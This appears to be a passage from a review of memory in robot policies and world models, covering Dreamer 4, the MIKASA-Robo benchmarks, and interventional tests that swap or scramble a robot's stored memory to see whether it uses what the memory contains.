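*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) replaced the recurrent network with a state-space layer, a type of recurrence designed to retain information over long sequences. The agent matched Dreamer in the smallest of four mazes, clearly beat it in the others and exceeded human scores in all but the largest. Episodes last up to 4,000 steps, so the results show that a world model can use a fixed-size state over long episodes if it has a suitable form of memory. However, the agent also sees parts of the maze again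 as it walks, which refreshes the state.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the newest Dreamer, which replaces the recurrent state with a transformer that receives the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. People playing Minecraft inside the model, which generated every image, could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or looking away from an object and back. In the best earlier model, they could complete 5.

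The generated world is consistent only within those 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. On the three-wipe plate, a window of that length would raise the best possible success rate only from 15% to 25%.

An agent trained inside the Dreamer 4 world model, using only recorded Minecraft play, made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. A player needs about 24,000 actions to reach a diamond, so many things besides memory could explain the low diamond rate.

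MemoryVAM's generated video also stays closer to real video over longer stretches. When Jiang and colleagues predicted 128 frames in chunks of 16, memory reduced the distance between generated and real video from 37.8 to 19.8 for VPP and from 26.1 to 16.2 for Cosmos-RF. Memory also helped Cosmos-RF on a single chunk of 16 frames (18.7 against 22.5), but the version without memory was slightly better at 32 and 64 frames. VPP without memory also kept generating movement after the task was complete, 1.11 times as much as before completion. Memory reduced this ratio to 0.46.

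## Testing whether a robot uses what its memory contains

A fact kept in a robot's memory is useful only if the robot acts on it. Most evidence so far comes from comparing a policy's success rate with and without memory. A higher rate with memory shows that adding it helped, but not that the robot used the stored facts to choose its actions.

Adding a memory module to a policy changes its computation as well as the information it receives. The module sends extra vectors through the network, and these can shift the robot's movements even if they contain nothing useful.

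The average success rate can also hide changes in individual rollouts. If memory turns 15 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures, the rate stays the same although 30 outcomes changed. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on simulated tasks that it attempted five times in a row. Carrying its memory over from earlier attempts changed 30.5% of outcomes in the last two attempts but lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

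### Shell Game and Remember Color

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 simulated tabletop tasks that several tests of memory use draw on. In Shell Game, one of three cups covers a ball and the robot has to touch that cup. In Remember Color, a coloured cube appears for five steps, the table is empty for five more, and then three, five or nine cubes of different colours appear. The robot has to choose the one that matches the first.

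A robot that picked one object at random and handled it perfectly would succeed 33% of the time in Shell Game. In Remember Color it would succeed 33%, 20% or 11% of the time, depending on the number of cubes.

MemoryVLA, which looks up merged features from earlier in the episode, scored 88% on Shell Game in a comparison table compiled by Yin and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report that it beat the best competing policy on that task by 41 points. On the three versions of Remember Color, it scored 44%, 30% and 20%, only about 10 points above guessing each time. SimpleMemVLA, which stores its past as ordinary video, scored 71%, 58% and 59%.

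### Hidden cues and visible controls

A benchmark can make memory easier to study by including tasks that don't need it. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) expands the original set to 90 tasks with written instructions. In 80 of them, the cue disappears before or while the robot acts on it. The other ten are controls in which the cue stays visible.

The hidden cues cover ten types of memory. In one type, the robot sees a set of objects and must later touch the object that was not among them. In another, a cue shown partway through a job specifies what to do after the job is finished. Programs with access to the simulator's hidden state produced 250 successful demonstrations of each task.

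For 70 tasks, the simulator's schedule sets the time between the cue disappearing and the robot being allowed to act on it. This information gap exceeds 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, in 28 tasks. The widest fixed window among the VLAs that Cherepanov and colleagues surveyed covers 16 frames. But the gap understates how long the robot must remember the cue. In 15 tasks the gap is zero because the robot may start as soon as the cue disappears, but the robot still needs the cue while it moves.

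Cherepanov and colleagues trained π0.5 without memory on 14 of the tasks, and it succeeded in 21.1% of rollouts. Seven of these tasks require a choice among equally likely objects. On those, π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts. Choosing one object at random per attempt and handling it perfectly would give about 35 successes, so there is no sign that π0.5 used the cue, as expected of a policy that can't remember it.

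The controls in this run give little evidence of how much of the failure was forgetting. Only two of the 14 tasks were controls, and in both the robot has to intercept a rolling ball. π0.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts on one and 5% on the other, an average of 22.5%, which is close to its 20.8% on the 12 tasks with hidden cues. The ball stays in view, but a single image doesn't show its speed, and the original MIKASA-Robo counted these as memory tasks.

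The results also don't show whether longer gaps are harder. The robot succeeded once in 60 attempts at the three longest tasks, but those tasks also required it to reproduce sets, sequences or traced shapes.

### Memory in a moving robot

MIKASA-Robo-MMM, the mobile version from Volovikov and colleagues, is set in a simulated kitchen. Its six tasks make the robot drive or turn away from what it has to remember, without giving it a map or its own position. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent for the memoryless control and the two best of the five policies with memory, MemER and HAMLET, which compresses the past into learned tokens.

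| Task | π0.5, no memory | MemER | HAMLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup back where it stood | 7 | 34 | 30 |
| Search cabinets without reopening one | 4 | 6 | 21 |
| Cook the vegetable shown in an earlier picture | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Reopen the drawer that was open at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shake the right bottle a set number of times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the order of jars on a shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |

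HAMLET runs on a different base model and handled objects better than the others, so its lead is only partly due to memory. MemoryVLA averaged 0.5%, less than the control.

Many failures came from clumsy grasping and driving, but in some the policy seemed not to use its memory. In the vegetable task, policies often took whichever vegetable was easiest to reach, whatever the picture had shown. In the drawer task, HAMLET mostly chose the bottom drawer. Watching a rollout doesn't show whether the memory lost the fact or the policy ignored it, so researchers have to change the memory and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

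### Changing the memory on purpose

Luo and colleagues do this with their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol. It compares rollouts that start from the same random seed and differ only in what happens to the memory:

- Block the reads, so that the memory returns nothing. This measures the total benefit of memory, including any effect of the extra computation.
- Repeat the rollout exactly, to measure how often the outcome changes by itself.
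- Make a tiny numerical change, which moves each stored number to the next value the computer can represent.
- Replace a record with an equivalent one from another episode, such as one in which the target cube had the same colour.
- Replace a record with one that contains a different fact, such as another colour.

Suppose that in n pairs of rollouts, b succeed only with the original memory and c succeed only with the changed one. The net benefit of the original memory is (b − c)/n, and the share of outcomes that changed is (b + c)/n. If the policy uses the stored colour, replacing the record with one that has a different colour should change more outcomes than replacing it with an equivalent record. The protocol tests whether the colour itself matters by taking the difference between the shares of outcomes changed by these two replacements.

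Luo and colleagues set thresholds for many of the individual experiments beforehand, but they wrote the protocol's four general questions and the criteria for answering them after the experiments had ended.

### Shell Game with the cameras off

Luo and colleagues ran the MIKASA-Robo tests on a publicly shared model with MemoryVLA's architecture, not an official release. They ran Shell Game both with the cameras working and with them off from step 6, just after the cups covered the ball. Each row of the table comes from 200 pairs of rollouts.

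| Cameras | Success, reads on | Success, reads blocked | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working throughout | 94.0% | 93.5% | 5 |
| Off from step 6 | 73.5% | 69.5% | 10 |

With the cameras working, the memory made no detectable difference. With them off, it helped in nine rollouts and hurt in one, a result unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain is probably below 8 points, and Luo and colleagues had set 10 points as the minimum for a substantial gain. Performance fell by about 20 points without the cameras, so seeing the cups mattered much more than reading the memory.

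The robot also succeeded in 69.5% of rollouts with neither sight nor memory, about twice the rate of a single guess. One likely reason is that any touch of the right cup counts as a success, even after the robot has touched a wrong one. In a separate run with the cameras working, the robot reached the right cup first in only about half of its successes, 88 of 177 with memory reads on and 88 of 178 with reads blocked. The arm may also have started moving towards the right cup before the cameras went off, in which case its pose would have indicated which cup was right.

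If the published comparison used the same rule, MemoryVLA's 88% on Shell Game partly measures how readily the policy tries another cup.

Luo and colleagues then scrambled the memory with the cameras off, in 400 pairs per condition. Shuffling the numbers within each record changed 6.75% of outcomes, and 23 of those 27 changes were for the worse. Drawing new numbers with the same average and spread changed 7.25%. The tiny numerical change altered 1.0% of outcomes, and exact repeats altered none. The stored values therefore affected the robot, but neither kind of scrambling turns "ball on the left" into "ball on the right", so the test can't show that the robot used the ball's position.

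### A tiny change that altered 11.9% of outcomes

Remember Color allows a more direct test because researchers can swap one colour for another. Luo and colleagues used a version of the model whose memory lasts across two attempts at the same episode. Before the second attempt, they replaced the contents of the stored records but kept their search keys, so the policy's first lookup found the same records as before.

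Across 388 pairs with three or five colours, the outcome changed in 14.2% of cases when the record had a different colour, 13.1% when the record was equivalent, and 11.9% with the tiny numerical change. Exact repeats changed no outcomes.

Nearly all of the 14.2% appeared even when the colour stayed the same. Without the equivalent records and the tiny change, it could have been mistaken for evidence that the robot used the colour. The exact repeats skipped the routine that writes changed records into memory, so that routine may have caused some of the 11.9%.

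This result is weak evidence that memory in general goes unused, for several reasons:

- The model could barely do the task. In a related run it succeeded 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, close to the guessing rates of 33.3% and 20%. A policy that doesn't recall the colour has no recall for a false record to mislead.
- The second attempt shows the coloured cube again, so the robot doesn't need its record of the first.
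- The replaced records did not always last. In 17% to 30% of attempts, at least one of the policy's decisions used no intact replacement.
- The test could miss modest effects. According to Luo and colleagues' simulations, if a different colour really changed 5 percentage points more outcomes than an equivalent record, the test would still declare the two equivalent 29% of the time.

### The trained plugin

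Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the same model's memory with further training. They froze the large backbone and used the benchmark's demonstrations to train the parts that retrieve stored information and combine it with the current view, which total about 428 million parameters.

The training worked by the usual measure, the error in predicted actions on unseen demonstrations. That error was 0.123 with the correct memory, 0.228 with an empty one and 0.148 with a mismatched one. The mismatched memory gave about three-quarters of the correct memory's improvement over an empty one, so much of the gain didn't depend on the memory containing the right facts.

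On the robot, the trained memory lowered the success rate. Across 500 pairs of rollouts in five tasks, the model succeeded in 18.4% with an empty memory and 10.2% with a working one. Before this training, it succeeded in 41.4% and 39.8%, respectively. In the copycat problem, too, prediction error falls while behaviour gets worse.

Luo and colleagues suspect a mismatch between training and use, but they did not test this explanation. The demonstrations lasted 12 to 20 frames, while the robot's own rollouts lasted 60 to 90, and in training the memory held an expert's movements instead of the robot's.

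### ChainBench

Luo and colleagues built ChainBench for the protocol. Each test is a chain of episodes in a simulated kitchen. An early episode reveals which drawer holds an object. Later episodes in the same scene add other records, and in some chains the object moves to a different drawer. Finally, the robot faces closed drawers that look the same wherever the object is, and it must choose one with no second try. π0.5 then carries out the choice.

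The main experiment has 202 chains with two possible drawers.

| Information behind the choice | Right drawer | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| The first recorded fact, without later updates | 52.0% | 39.1% |
| Correct, up-to-date records | 100% | 74.3% |
| The answer itself | 100% | 74.3% |

Without memory, the robot chose the right drawer 53.0% of the time, close to a coin toss. It completed the task in 74.3% of chains when it had the right drawer, so its expected score without memory is 53.0% of 74.3%, or 39.4%, almost exactly its actual score. With correct records, it always chose the right drawer, and the remaining failures came from the arm.

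Luo and colleagues recorded the robot's attempt at each drawer once per chain and reused the recordings in every row, so once the choices in the last two rows matched, their results had to match too. Reusing the recordings also keeps out motor noise, which is large here. Replaying an identical instruction changed about 27% of outcomes.

A record can also be out of date. In 97 chains, the drawer holding the object changed partway through, and a system that kept the old record chose wrongly every time.

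ChainBench does not show that a robot policy has learned to use its memory, because a fixed script makes the choice. The script compares stored image features with typical features for each drawer, and the set-up guarantees that the latest relevant record is available. In a separate test, the script changed its choice in all 401 chains when it received a different fact, and in none when it received an equivalent record or a tiny numerical change. A system that uses the stored fact should behave this way, but the result was almost guaranteed because the script was written to look up that fact.

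The script's set-up avoids a large part of the problem, which is finding the right record. In an earlier version of the test, a simple search for the stored episode that looked most like the present one failed in all 211 chains because it always returned a similar-looking episode that didn't contain the answer.

### Policies that follow a swapped memory

Some learned policies respond to the content of their memory. Yin and colleagues edited the past video that SimpleMemVLA receives and kept everything else the same. On Remember Color, they replaced a magenta cue with a red one, and the robot grasped the red block. On RoboMME's PickXTimes, they hid one completed pick from the video, and the robot counted one fewer and made an extra pick. Hiding a stretch of video that contained no relevant event changed nothing. These are individual cases, but they come from a policy that can do the tasks.

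In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) ran a stricter test on Mem-0, the policy built for RMBench. They made pairs of episodes that have different pasts but end in exactly the same camera images, joint positions and instruction. They then gave Mem-0 the memory from each episode in turn and scored the next action chunk.

The task was Put Back Block, in which the robot returns a block to its original pad. Mem-0 had just completed it in all 20 ordinary rollouts. Swapping the memories changed its action in all 64 pairs, but the action headed for the correct pad only 72.9% of the time. In 20 pairs, Mem-0 headed for the correct pad with both memories and all three random seeds. The errors clustered at one pad, where it was correct 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86% at each of the other three.

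Swap Blocks was a clearer case of the robot reacting to its memory without using what it contained. When the robot had to choose an empty tray, changing the memory altered its movement in all 24 pairs but never its choice of tray.

A single chunk can understate the influence of memory, because the robot may commit to a pad later. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced the memory during ordinary Put Back rollouts with one from an episode that had used another pad. The robot then went to the other episode's pad in all 48 cases. In Swap Blocks, wiping the memory partway through left 6 successes in 36 rollouts, compared with 26 when the memory was not wiped. Restoring only the 4,096-byte anchor frame raised successes to 20, the same number as restoring the whole memory.

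On a real two-armed robot with a retrained Mem-0, the memory's content had much less effect. In a version of Put Back Block, the robot chose the pad that matched its memory in 6 of 32 attempts, chose the wrong pad in 6, and made no clear choice in most of the others. Changing the random seed moved its planned joint positions about nine times as much as swapping the memory did.
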